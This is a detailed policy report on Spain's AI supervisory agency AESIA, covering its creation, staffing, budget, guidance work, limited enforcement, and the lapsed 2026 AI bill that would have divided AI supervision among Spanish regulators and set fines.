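# Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) and the choice between a dedicated AI regulator and existing ones

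## What the EU AI Act requires of each country, and how Spain created its agency first

The Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) is Spain's state agency for supervising artificial intelligence. The Spanish government created it by royal decree in August 2023 and based it in A Coruña, in the north-west. Its central task is to enforce the EU AI Act in Spain, although EU lawmakers did not adopt the Act until June 2024. People usually call AESIA the first dedicated national AI supervisor in the EU. Several other governments have given the same work to existing bodies, including telecoms regulators and a cybersecurity agency, so Spain is the obvious place to look for evidence on whether AI needs its own regulator.

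### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates and sets heavier duties for riskier uses. It applies directly in all 27 member states.

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission counts nine such practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. There are narrow exceptions. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers added the ninth ban in 2026, after "nudification" apps had spread. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

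The Act allows high-risk systems under certain conditions, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, rating people for credit and examining visa applications. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by those laws, such as a lift or a toy, can also be high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of the data, build in logging and human oversight, write detailed documentation, and reach a high level of accuracy and cybersecurity.

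Transparency duties are lighter. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable, and deepfakes need a visible label. All other AI systems, including spam filters and most video games, carry no obligations under the Act. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the estimate when it drafted the proposal was that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group.

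General-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have separate rules. Their providers have duties on transparency and copyright, and if a model could pose systemic risks, its provider must also assess and reduce them. Only the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, calls the Act's enforcement a hybrid, in which the Commission supervises the models and member states supervise most of the systems that people build and use. Marcelin also reports a concern among researchers that the national part still dominates, which could make enforcement uneven across countries.

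The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved some oversight from national agencies to the AI Office in Brussels. The AI Office now supervises certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. A national agency such as AESIA therefore has a somewhat smaller remit than its founders expected in 2023.

The same law changed the timetable. Lawmakers had originally set August 2026 for the high-risk duties under Annex III and August 2027 for those under Annex I, and the Omnibus put them back by sixteen and twelve months. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), they blamed late technical standards and guidance, and also the late arrival of national authorities. Spain had set up its own authority almost three years earlier, so on that second count at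 least it had a head start. The current dates, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are these:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for states to name authorities and adopt penalties |
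| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; end of the grace period for marking the output of older generative systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for testing AI systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III |
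| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

### What Article 70 asks of each country

*Article 70*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority for national enforcement. Both terms come from EU product law, and the two kinds of authority differ mainly in when they act.

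A notifying authority approves and oversees the organisations that test high-risk systems before they reach the market. These organisations must be independent of the companies whose systems they assess. A market surveillance authority oversees systems once they are on sale or in use. It can ask for documents, evaluate the systems, require corrections and impose fines. Under *Article 74* in the European Commission's edition, providers of high-risk systems must also give it access to their training, validation and testing data where its work requires this. To see source code, the authority must give reasons, show that it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and have exhausted the other ways of checking or found them insufficient.

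One market surveillance authority in each country must also serve as the single point of contact for the Commission, other governments and the public.

Article 70 also requires these bodies to act independently, impartially and without bias. States must give them enough money, equipment and people, including permanent staff who between them understand AI technology, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant standards. Governments must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate. The first report was due on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for naming the authorities.

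The Act lets each state appoint "any kind of public entity" to do the job, according to its own organisation and needs (*Recital 153*, European Commission edition). One authority can do all the work, or several can share it. A government can create a new agency, as Spain did, or give the work to an existing regulator.

This freedom has limits, which restrict how much a single AI agency can do. For AI in regulated products, the default supervisor is the authority that already oversees the product. For AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services, it is the financial supervisor. A state may depart from both defaults if it ensures coordination. But for AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes, the supervisor must be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions, including independence. A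 country could therefore have one new agency enforce the whole Act only if it made that agency as independent as a data protection authority.

Most governments missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of the designations, found that most states were behind schedule one week before it, and that some had announced nothing while others had not put their announcements into law. Marcelin notes that by March 2026 the Commission's list had points of contact for only eight of the 27 countries.

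### From a 2020 strategy to a decree in 2023

Spain had started much earlier, with its National AI Strategy of 2020. The government then wrote the strategy into its recovery plan, the programme of investments and reforms that Spain drew up to receive EU money after the pandemic.

The first legal step was a provision in Spain's budget law for 2022, Law 22/2021 of 28 December 2021. It authorised the government to promote a law creating an AI supervisory agency, which was to be a state agency with its own legal personality, its own assets and autonomy in its management. Spanish public-sector rules require a law to create each new state agency, and the government met this requirement a year later through Law 28/2022 of 21 December 2022, which mainly concerns start-up companies.

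By then the cabinet had already chosen the city. In March 2022 the government had set up a procedure for choosing the seats of state bodies, as part of a policy of spreading them around the country. Cities applied to host the AI agency, and the government published its assessment of the applications with its decision. The cabinet picked A Coruña on 5 December 2022, sixteen days before the start-up law. One criterion was whether a city could provide a suitable building with equipment, and A Coruña offered La Terraza, a municipal building in the Méndez Núñez gardens. The statute now names that building as the agency's seat, and the government could move the agency only by repeating the procedure.

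The cabinet put *Real Decreto 729/2023* on an urgent track on 13 June 2023 and approved the text on 22 August. The decree appeared in the state gazette, the BOE (2023), on 2 September and took effect the next day. The government then had three months to convene the agency's governing council, which would bring the agency into operation.

The government used an urgent procedure for the decree, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, mainly because it wanted a supervisory body ready for the Act, as it explained in the preamble. The draft Act would have obliged every member state to select a "national supervisory authority" to oversee the Act, coordinate the national work, serve as the contact point for the Commission and represent the country on the European board. The recovery plan was another motive, since the government presented the agency as fulfilling a commitment in it. The EU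 pays out recovery money as countries carry out their commitments, so Spain probably also had a financial reason to keep to schedule, though the preamble does not mention one.

Until EU rules applied, the government planned for AESIA to supervise on a voluntary basis, through quality seals for responsible AI, test environments for developers of high-risk and general-purpose systems, and practical guides to the coming requirements.

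Spain took a risk by designing its agency from a draft of the Act, and the final law offers a less unified role than Spain had planned for. The final Act has no single "national supervisory authority". Article 70 instead provides for notifying and market surveillance authorities, and product, financial and data protection regulators are responsible for parts of the field. Spain also still needed a further national law to assign supervisory responsibilities and set penalties, which the decree could not do in advance.

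### The statute: a regulator inside a ministry's structure

AESIA is legally a state agency (*agencia estatal*). It manages itself day to day, but it carries out the government's policies and belongs to a ministry, named in the decree as the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), by contrast, is an independent administrative authority, which the government may not instruct.

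The statute lists twelve functions, and most of them have little to do with policing. The first ten concern support and promotion:

- running test environments
- encouraging energy-efficient AI and AI that helps with environmental problems
- working against discriminatory bias, with particular attention to gender and ethnic origin
- creating a voluntary certification scheme for private organisations
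- studying trends and social effects
- training, public information, partnerships with companies and help with public AI programmes

Supervision comes eleventh, and the twelfth item covers whatever later laws might add. The order need not reflect priorities, but it fits the situation in 2023, when the agency could begin promotion at once but not enforcement.

On paper, AESIA has broad enforcement powers. It may inspect, verify and sanction, and it holds every administrative power it needs for its purposes except expropriation. But its statute ties the power to sanction to what European rules on AI provide, and contains no list of offences or scale of fines of its own. The statute also preserves the roles of existing regulators, so AESIA was never meant to be the only body dealing with AI. The health ministry and the medicines agency keep their role in medicines and medical devices, and the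 labour ministry and its inspectorate keep theirs in employment.

Control over the agency runs through the ministry. The Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI, a political appointee one rank below the minister, is automatically AESIA's president. The governing council (*Consejo Rector*) has nine members:

| Seats | Who holds them |
|---|---|
| 1 | The president, i.e. the Secretary of State |
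| 1 | The agency's director |
| 4 | Officials of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation |
| 1 | An official of the finance ministry |
| 1 | An official of the industry ministry |
| 1 | An outside AI expert, on the joint proposal of two advisory bodies |

The council decides by majority, and the president breaks ties. The parent ministry holds five of the nine votes, through the president and four officials. The council has to meet only once every six months. It appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal. The director runs the agency with a general secretariat and two departments, one for reports and testing infrastructure and the other for certification, trends, coordination and training.

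The statute provides for "technical independence" and full autonomy in exercising the agency's powers. It is debatable whether this satisfies Article 70 when a serving member of the government's team chairs the council. The consolidated text of the statute in the BOE showed no amendments as of May 2025, nine months after the AI Act entered into force.

### In what sense Spain was first

Spain's claim to be first needs some care, because Malta had a technology regulator five years earlier. The Parliament of Malta's *Act No. XXXI of 2018* (2018) set up the Malta Digital Innovation Authority and gave it regulatory functions over "innovative technology". The Act's long title singles out distributed or decentralised technology, which includes blockchains, and does not mention AI. A legal guide on the authority's website describes an AI certification programme from 2019, which the authority billed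 as the first national one in the world. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (2024) later presented AI as part of its mission from the start.

Malta's authority is a real precedent, since it worked on AI before AESIA existed. But it was a general technology regulator that covered AI as one subject among several, and its formal role in AI oversight began after AESIA's founding. Gauci (2025), in *Malta Takes The Next Step In AI Regulation*, dates the start of that role to amendments of 2024. The Government of Malta's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations, 2025* (2025), which implement the EU Act, followed in October 2025.

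Spain was the first EU country to found a national agency specifically for supervising AI, but this does not mean that it was the first to have a working enforcer of the AI Act. In April 2026, the European Commission's list *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* had eight national contact points, and AESIA was the only one with AI in its name. The others were three communications regulators (Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia), a consumer protection centre (Latvia), a data protection commission (Luxembourg), a cybersecurity agency (Italy) and a government minister (Ireland). The list marked three of the eight countries as not yet having adopted their decision in final form. Spain was one of them, more than two and a half years after the decree.

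## What AESIA has done since it opened in 2024

AESIA got its first director in June 2024, nine months after its statute took effect. The governing council chose Ignasi Belda, a computer engineer with a doctorate in AI for the life sciences, from 106 applications, according to the trade news site ESMARTCITY (2024). The government presented the agency in A Coruña the same month. In its slides, La Moncloa (2024), the prime minister's office, gave AESIA a key role in supervising AI, certifying it and encouraging debate about it. The agency has since produced a good deal of guidance and advice but has done much less enforcement.

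### Staff and directors

The first employees started work in the summer of 2024, from home. That November, deputies from the People's Party, the main opposition party, sent the government written questions about the agency. The government replied on 11 December 2024 that it planned to have up to 80 employees "between 2024 and 2025" (Gobierno de España, *Respuesta del Gobierno*). It said those who had already joined included the director, the secretary general, two heads of division, a deputy director and some administrative staff. It expected everyone to be working in A Coruña by the end of the year.

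AESIA began working on site in A Coruña in February 2025, according to the ministry's *The AESIA begins its on-site activity in the city of A Coruña* (2025). The city council lent it part of the Casa de Veeduría while La Terraza, the agency's official seat, was fully renovated. The agency seems to have since moved to La Terraza, which the Galician technology site Código Cero gave as its address in September 2026.

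AESIA grew more slowly than the government had planned. It had around 30 staff on 1 August 2025, according to a review of its first year (AESIA, 2025). The ministry forecast 55 staff in the following quarter in *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025), dated 19 December.

That announcement also ended Belda's time in charge, after eighteen months. The ministry spoke of a "new stage" for the agency and did not explain why he was leaving. The governing council had unanimously approved Alberto Gago as his successor the day before, with effect from 7 January 2026, according to the notice in the BOE (2026). Gago had worked for eight years at the European Commission and then for the Spanish Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI, where he helped to design the AI sandbox, set up AESIA and negotiate the AI Act. He clearly knows the subject,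 but he came straight from the office whose head presides over the agency, so his appointment did not make the agency more independent of the ministry.

Recruitment has remained slow under Gago. AESIA opened a competition for 19 permanent posts in March 2025 and published the result fifteen months later, in its *Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia* (2026) of 1 July. The resolution lists 15 appointees, leaving four posts unfilled. Eight took general graduate posts, five took specialist posts in AI innovation, computing or mathematics, and two work on communications and institutional relations. A separate competition, opened in March 2026, had only reached the final list of admitted candidates when AESIA issued a further resolution on 23 July.

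If all 15 posts were in addition to the 55 staff forecast for early 2026, the agency would have about 70 people, still short of the 80 promised for 2025. The number could be lower, since the forecast may already have included some of these posts.

### Money

AESIA started without a budget of its own. Under a transitional rule in its statute, the ministry pays the agency's costs until parliament approves a separate budget for it. That was still the case in July 2025, when the minister signed *Orden TDF/774/2025, de 11 de julio, de delegación de competencias* (2025). The order gave the director more control over spending, including the power to manage the payroll and approve other expenses from the ministry's funds, up to €4 million under each of two delegations. These limits don't show how much the agency spends.

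The most recent figures are from August 2026, when the cabinet allowed AESIA to commit money for future years beyond the normal legal limits. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026) lists the planned agreements and services, in euros:

| Purpose | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support with management tasks | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| Agreements for AI chairs | 425,000 | 900,000 | 675,000 |
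| Setting up and running an AI sandbox | – | 567,180 | 960,000 |
| Agreement with CiTIUS, a research centre in Santiago de Compostela | 63,750 | 135,000 | 101,250 |
| Agreement on testing in real environments | 63,750 | 135,000 | 101,250 |
| Agreement on AI security | 42,500 | 90,000 | 67,500 |
| Case-file system | – | 100,000 | – |
| Auxiliary services | – | 55,000 | – |
| Total | 1,095,000 | 2,982,180 | 2,655,000 |

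This is only part of the budget (it excludes salaries, for example), but it gives some idea of priorities. Management support and AI chairs account for more than 60% of this money. No line is specifically for inspections, although the testing agreement and the case-file system could both support them.

The government has also counted on AESIA's staff to help other regulators. In its impact assessment for the draft AI law, it predicted no extra cost, partly because other authorities could arrange for AESIA to handle the more technical side of supervision. The AEPD, the data protection agency, quoted this reasoning in its legal report on the draft. The assumption was optimistic, since AESIA had about 30 people in the summer of 2025.

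The president of the AEPD, an older regulator, also complained in June 2026 that the agency's regulatory challenges had grown but its resources had not, according to ElHuffPost's *España es el país de la UE que más sanciona* (2026). Having the AEPD supervise AI, instead of creating a new agency, would therefore not have guaranteed a supervisor with enough resources.

### The sandbox and the sixteen guides

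AESIA's most substantial product is a set of guides to the AI Act, which came out of a sandbox that the agency did not lead. The government set up the sandbox through Royal Decree 817/2023 in November 2023, when AESIA had a statute but no director. Developers and public authorities worked through real use cases together in a controlled setting, to find out what each of the Act's requirements would mean in practice before it became binding.

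In its December 2025 announcement, the ministry credited the sandbox to the Secretary of State's office and said that AESIA had "collaborated". Belda similarly said that AESIA had worked closely with the ministry's directorate for AI on the sandbox, in MAPFRE Global Risks' *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026), an interview in an insurer's magazine. Gago was less careful about the distinction in April 2026, when he listed the sandbox's launch among the agency's own lines of work.

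The next sandbox will probably be more clearly AESIA's own. The spending plan above includes about €1.5 million to set one up and run it in 2027 and 2028.

The guides themselves are practical. datos.gob.es (2026), the government's open data portal, goes through all sixteen:

- Guide 1 introduces the Act's obligations, dates and roles. Guide 2 uses examples and decision trees to help a company work out whether, say, its recruitment software is high-risk.
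- Guide 3 covers conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. It explains the two routes, an internal check by the provider and an assessment by an outside certifier.
- Guides 4 to 15 deal with individual duties: quality management, risk management, human oversight, data, transparency, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, logs, monitoring after sale, incident reports and technical documentation.
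- Guide 16 is a manual for thirteen checklists.

The checklists turn the legal requirements into questions that a company can answer itself. The company uses its answers to find gaps and plan how to close them, and keeps the completed lists as evidence of diligence in case a supervisor asks for it.

The guides are not binding. They are a stopgap until the EU's harmonised standards are ready, and the Commission is preparing its own guidance, which could differ. But they gave Spanish companies detailed guidance almost two years before the first high-risk duties apply. The agency has also had them translated into English for use elsewhere in the EU. Evidence of their effect is missing. Gago gave no figures for how many companies use the guides when he presented them to parliament, and there are none on the portal.

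### Advice at home and abroad

Anyone can send AESIA a question about AI through an online mailbox, which had received more than 500 queries by December 2025. In April 2026 Gago told a committee of the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house, that the agency had answered over 700 in the past year, on subjects from AI literacy to how to apply the Act, according to the official record. He also said its training had reached thousands of people. The same month the agency opened a think tank, the Laboratorio de Ideas, whose first subjects are disinformation and the gender gap.

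AESIA's staff seem to spend a lot of their time on EU work. They sit on more than twenty working groups of the Commission's AI Office, on subjects such as standards, sandboxes and the criteria for high-risk systems. Gago, AESIA's director, told parliament that Spain was one of the most active countries in these groups and the main promoter of the Act's ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual deepfakes. His position gave him an incentive to rate Spain's influence generously.

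There is firmer evidence that other governments want Spanish advice. Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) describes how AESIA received officials from Poland and Lithuania in A Coruña in September 2026. The agency advised them on applying the Act and showed them how it supervises AI and supports companies. The visits were part of a project under the Technical Support Instrument, a Commission programme that helps national administrations carry out reforms. The Commission chose the project from more than 300 proposals. The project is meant to improve implementation in three countries, including Spain, so AESIA is taking part to get help as well as to give it.

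### Supervision: monitoring, but no known fine

In its December 2024 answer, the government expected the agency to be able to inspect banned practices from February 2025, when the first bans took effect, and to have full power to fine from August 2025. The online newspaper El Plural repeated the August date in *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) and put the maximum fine at €35 million. The legal basis for AESIA's power to fine is less secure, because Spain has still not passed its own law on AI penalties. In August 2025, AESIA still wrote that it "will be designated" as a market surveillance authority.

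AESIA was nevertheless already monitoring the market for banned systems, according to the same review. Belda said in the MAPFRE interview that the agency makes random checks to gauge overall compliance and follows up claims from outsiders, which arrive through the mailbox, a European alert system or other public bodies. He did not give the number of checks or claims. The mailbox totals do not show either number, since they mix complaints with ordinary requests for advice.

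Gago has said publicly that no prohibited AI was operating in Spain for the time being. At the April hearing Andala Ubbi, a deputy from the left-wing party Sumar, asked how he could be so categorical, and what census of AI tools and what data he was relying on. Random checks and complaints can turn up banned systems but can't show that there are none, particularly when a system, such as emotion recognition software, is used inside a company.

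AESIA's closest thing to a public investigation concerns Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. In March 2026 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) announced that AESIA and the Women's Institute, a public equality body, would supply evidence to the European Commission's inquiry into Grok. By late April the agency was running technical tests on the Grok models, and the national cybersecurity institute had helped it collect documents. This is supervisory work that requires technical skill, but the Commission runs the case and AESIA's role is to pass on its findings.

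No fine, withdrawn system or formal case against a named company appears in the agency's first-year review, the ministry's account of Belda's term or Gago's opening statement to parliament. Inquiries can be confidential, so this doesn't prove there have been none. But a first fine under the AI Act would have been big news, and an agency this keen to present itself as a pioneer would very likely have announced it.

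Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, is much busier than AESIA. It received a record 30,931 complaints in 2025, 64% more than the year before, and imposed about €48.1 million in fines, according to apd.cat's *A 64% increase in leak claims* (2026). That is roughly 700 complaints every eight days. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AESIA, since data protection law has applied in full for years, while a national AI supervisor has little to enforce beyond the bans and the transparency duties until the high-risk duties start.

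Gago has answered doubts about the agency by telling the committee more than once that it is young but already working "at full capacity". A deputy from the far-right party Vox asked him there what was going wrong with AI supervision in Spain and how AESIA would avoid duplicating the AEPD's work. In September 2026 Gago rejected the idea that AI was out of control and called for more transparency and responsibility from developers, in La Región's *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté hoy “desbocada”* (2026). He said providers whose systems harm health or fundamental rights must accept the consequences. A month later he was friendlier to companies, saying in Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026) that regulation should become "a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation" and that the agency would support them as they adopted AI.

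## The 2026 AI bill: who would supervise what, the penalties, and how the bill stalled

The Spanish government wrote the law that AESIA was waiting for, but parliament never passed it. Getting from a first draft to a bill took more than fourteen months, and the bill lapsed in the autumn of 2026. It is still the most detailed plan for dividing AI supervision among Spanish authorities, and the next government will probably start from it.

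### From the 2025 draft to the 2026 bill

The cabinet approved a first draft in March 2025, and the ministry took public comments until 26 March (ESMARTCITY, 2025). The draft, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, had 37 articles. Besides penalties and supervision, it covered live facial recognition by the police in public places. The AI Act bans this with narrow exceptions, which police can use only if national law provides for them. The draft provided for them, and administrative courts would have authorised each use for specific people and within a limited time and area.

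The cabinet approved the final bill on 26 May 2026. Congress published it on 12 June as Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), now with 41 articles. A good deal had changed:

- The court procedure for live facial recognition was gone, but the penalties for using it without authorisation remained. The AEPD had pointed out this mismatch in an intermediate draft.
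- The 2025 draft set minimum as well as maximum fines. The bill had only maximums.
- The ministry had advertised a new "digital right" to have an AI system withdrawn after a serious incident, such as a death. In the bill, withdrawal was simply a measure that supervisors could order. Anyone could complain, but complaining did not make a person a party to the case.
- Ignoring a supervisor's corrective measures went from a very serious infringement to a serious one.
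- State bodies would have had to contribute to an inventory of their AI systems and each appoint an "AI delegate".
- The government promised to change AESIA's legal form.

The bill's rules on police use of facial recognition and its change to the electoral law had also become organic-law provisions, which need an absolute majority in Congress to pass. That majority was hard for a minority government to get.

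### Who would have supervised what

In the preamble, the government called its system of market supervision "decentralised", and justified this by the variety of AI systems and the expertise needed to supervise them. Article 5 divided the work as follows:

| Supervisor | Banned practices | High-risk systems and other duties |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA | Harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools | Critical infrastructure, education, employment, most essential services, most other emotion recognition, radio equipment, transparency duties |
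| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Scraping faces for databases, sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | Migration and borders; biometric identification and categorisation outside policing, courts and elections |
| General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ), which governs the judges | Predicting crime from profiling alone, live facial recognition by police | Policing and courts |
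| Bank of Spain | – | Credit scoring by the institutions it supervises |
| CNMV, the securities regulator | – | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | – | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product-safety authorities | – | AI in regulated products, except radio equipment |

The notifying authority for the sensitive uses in Annex III would have been the ministry's own Directorate-General for AI.

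The bill gave AESIA the largest share of supervision, with half of the eight original bans and most of the everyday uses that affect workers, students and people claiming benefits. Much of the rest followed the AI Act's defaults for financial and product AI. But giving the AEPD biometrics outside policing was largely Spain's own choice, which the government explained by citing the agency's specialisation. The boldest choice was the CGPJ, which already oversees how courts handle personal data but would have had to inspect police software for the first time.

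The bill also left out the AI Act's ninth ban, on sexual deepfakes, which Spain had campaigned for. Its article on banned practices covered only the first eight, points (a) to (h) of Article 5. AESIA would have supervised the ninth by default, but Congress would have had to add an infringement for breaching it.

### AESIA as "arbiter"

The government's slides, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), called AESIA the "arbiter" of this arrangement and stressed that Spain was using its existing sector authorities. AESIA's coordinating powers were these:

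- **Default authority.** AESIA would supervise any duty that the bill gave to nobody else, and any new ban until the cabinet chose a supervisor.
- **Stand-in.** If a product-safety authority told AESIA that it lacked the staff, money or technical means to supervise AI, AESIA would take over until the authority had them.
- **Complaints window.** People could send any complaint under the AI Act to AESIA, which had ten working days to forward it to the right authority.
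- **Joint commission.** AESIA would chair and run a commission of all the market surveillance authorities, including the regional ones.

It would also have published every authority's penalties, run the sandbox that the AI Act requires and acted as Spain's single point of contact.

AESIA could not have settled a dispute, so "arbiter" is too strong a word. The joint commission's decisions did not bind the CGPJ or independent administrative authorities such as the AEPD, and it was to work with the other authorities by consensus. An authority whose decision might affect another's field had to ask for that authority's opinion first, but the bill did not oblige it to follow that opinion. The stand-in rule was also weak, because it depended on an authority admitting that it couldn't do its job and assumed that AESIA, itself short of staff, would have people to spare.

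Jove Villares (2025) had already warned about this problem in the 2025 draft. The legal study identifies where supervisors would most likely overlap and most need to coordinate.

### One bank, five AI systems

Suppose a Spanish bank uses five AI systems. Under the bill it would have had four AI supervisors:

| System | Status under the AI Act | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants' CVs | High-risk (employment) | AESIA |
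| Software that reads the emotions of call-centre staff | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons | AESIA |
| A model that scores loan applicants | High-risk (credit) | Bank of Spain |
| A model that prices life insurance for the bank's insurance arm | High-risk (insurance) | Insurance directorate |
| Cameras that match visitors' faces against a list of known fraudsters | High-risk (remote identification) | AEPD |

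If the bank used face recognition only to check that a customer logging in was who they claimed to be, that would not count as high-risk remote identification.

A customer who had been refused both a loan and life insurance could have sent two complaints to AESIA, which would have passed them to two different authorities. The AEPD would also have kept its data protection powers over all five systems, and the labour inspectorate would have kept its powers over working conditions.

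The advantage of this arrangement is that the Bank of Spain knows far more about credit models than a new AI agency does. The drawback is that several authorities would have interpreted the same duties, such as human oversight and data quality, for one company. The joint commission was supposed to keep those interpretations consistent, but it could only have tried to persuade the AEPD.

### The fines

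The bill classed infringements as very serious, serious or minor. Using a banned system or failing to report a serious incident was very serious. Most other breaches were serious, such as selling a high-risk system without the required conformity assessment, not labelling a deepfake or obstructing an inspection. Minor infringements were mostly formal, such as leaving out contact details. They also included failing to request authorisation to search recorded footage for a suspect with facial recognition, which seems out of place in that class.

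Each class had a ceiling with two parts, a fixed sum and a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. The higher figure applied to most companies. For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, the authority could use the lower one. The table works this out for a large company with a turnover of €2 billion and a small one with €4 million:

| Infringement | Ceiling | Large company | Small company |
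|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious: banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €280,000 |
| Very serious: unreported serious incident | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €120,000 |
| Serious | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €40,000 |
| Minor | €500,000 or 0.5% | €10 million | €20,000 |

The percentage determines the maximum fine in both cases. For the large company, 7% of €2 billion is €140 million, which is more than €35 million, while for the small one, 7% of €4 million is €280,000, which is less.

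The fixed sums set the ceiling for companies in between. For a company with a turnover of €100 million that is too big to count as medium-sized, 7% is only €7 million, so the ceiling is €35 million, or 35% of turnover. The maximum fine is therefore largest, relative to turnover, for companies just above the medium-sized threshold. These are only ceilings, and authorities would have had to weigh the harm, the company's size and its cooperation when setting a fine.

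Companies that gave up administrative appeals could also have halved a fine, with 25% off for admitting responsibility and another 25% for paying early. This would have reduced the large company's fine from €140 million to €70 million.

Spain's bill set lower maximum fines than the AI Act for most breaches of the high-risk rules. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for these breaches, whereas the bill classed most of them as serious, with a maximum of €7.5 million or 1%.

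The bill would have exempted public bodies from fines, as the AI Act allows each country to do. The supervisor would instead have declared the infringement, issued a warning and ordered corrections, and the officials involved could have faced disciplinary action. The bill's preamble gives little justification for the exemption. The usual reason is that fining a ministry only moves public money from one account to another.

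The exemption would have mattered most for the CGPJ and the AEPD, because they would have supervised AI used by police forces, courts and border authorities, which are all public bodies. The two supervisors could have fined the companies that supply the AI, but not the public bodies that use it.

### Was AESIA independent enough to supervise election AI?

The bill would also amend the electoral law to make AESIA the supervisor of AI systems meant to influence how people vote. Article 74(8) of the AI Act applies to these systems and requires their supervisor to be as independent as a data protection authority.

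AESIA did not meet that condition, because the ministry controls its council. The government seems to have known this, since it delayed the election task until AESIA's legal form had changed.

The second additional provision would have given the government six months from the law taking effect to propose new rules guaranteeing AESIA's full independence. Nobody would have been allowed to give the agency instructions on supervision, inspections or penalties. Its senior managers would have been appointed for fixed terms through a transparent procedure, and could have been dismissed only on listed grounds.

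These guarantees would probably have been enough for Article 74(8), but the bill only required the government to start the reform within six months and set no deadline for finishing it. It also did not say which kind of public body AESIA would become, although the guarantees resemble those of an independent administrative authority. It was unclear who would supervise election AI before the reform was complete. The rule making AESIA the default supervisor might have given it that job early, which would have defeated the purpose of the delay.

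### What worried the data protection agency

The AEPD's main objection, set out in its legal report, was that the government's forecast of no extra cost broke the AI Act's rule on adequate resources. It estimated that it needed €3 million for a new AI unit with 31 posts and seven support posts, and another €450,000 for the tasks added in a later draft. In the AEPD's view, technical help from AESIA would not have solved the problem, because someone still had to handle complaints, record incidents and carry out inspections.

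The AEPD also worried about its independence, because the intermediate draft let a directorate of the ministry penalise certification bodies, and the AEPD would have acted as one for some systems used by public authorities. Its lawyers questioned whether it should supervise AI in criminal investigations, where the CGPJ and the prosecution service already had a role.

The government accepted several of these points. The final bill exempted the AEPD from the directorate's penalties when it certified such systems, allowed AESIA to help other authorities only where this would not compromise their independence, and gave policing to the CGPJ. The bill contained no money for the AEPD.

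Aguiar (2026), in *Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD): "No llegamos tan lejos como China o EEUU"*, reported that the AEPD's president, Lorenzo Cotino, was still concerned in June 2026 that the bill did not rely enough on his agency. Cotino also expected facial recognition to come to public spaces in Spain and said it needed safeguards. His concern about the bill is slightly at odds with the legal report, which had asked the government to reconsider part of the AEPD's role.

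### How the bill lapsed

Members of Congress had until 30 June 2026 to propose amendments. The bill was still with the Economy committee in August, when the documentation department of the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) prepared a dossier on it.

Parliament was then dissolved, with an election on 29 November. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills pending at that point, along with 220 proposals from parliamentary groups, regions and others. All of them lapse, including bill 121/000096, and the new parliament will debate them only if someone submits them again. A caretaker government in Spain may not send bills to parliament, so a new government bill has to wait until a new government is in office.

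The delay matters more for the bans and the transparency duties, which already apply, than for the main duties on high-risk systems, which have not started yet.

### Can AESIA fine anyone now?

AESIA very probably cannot impose fines, despite the claim in El Plural that it has had full power to do so since August 2025. That was the EU deadline for countries to have penalties in place. In March 2025, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2025) said that from that August authorities would apply the penalty rules in the draft law, but those rules never became law.

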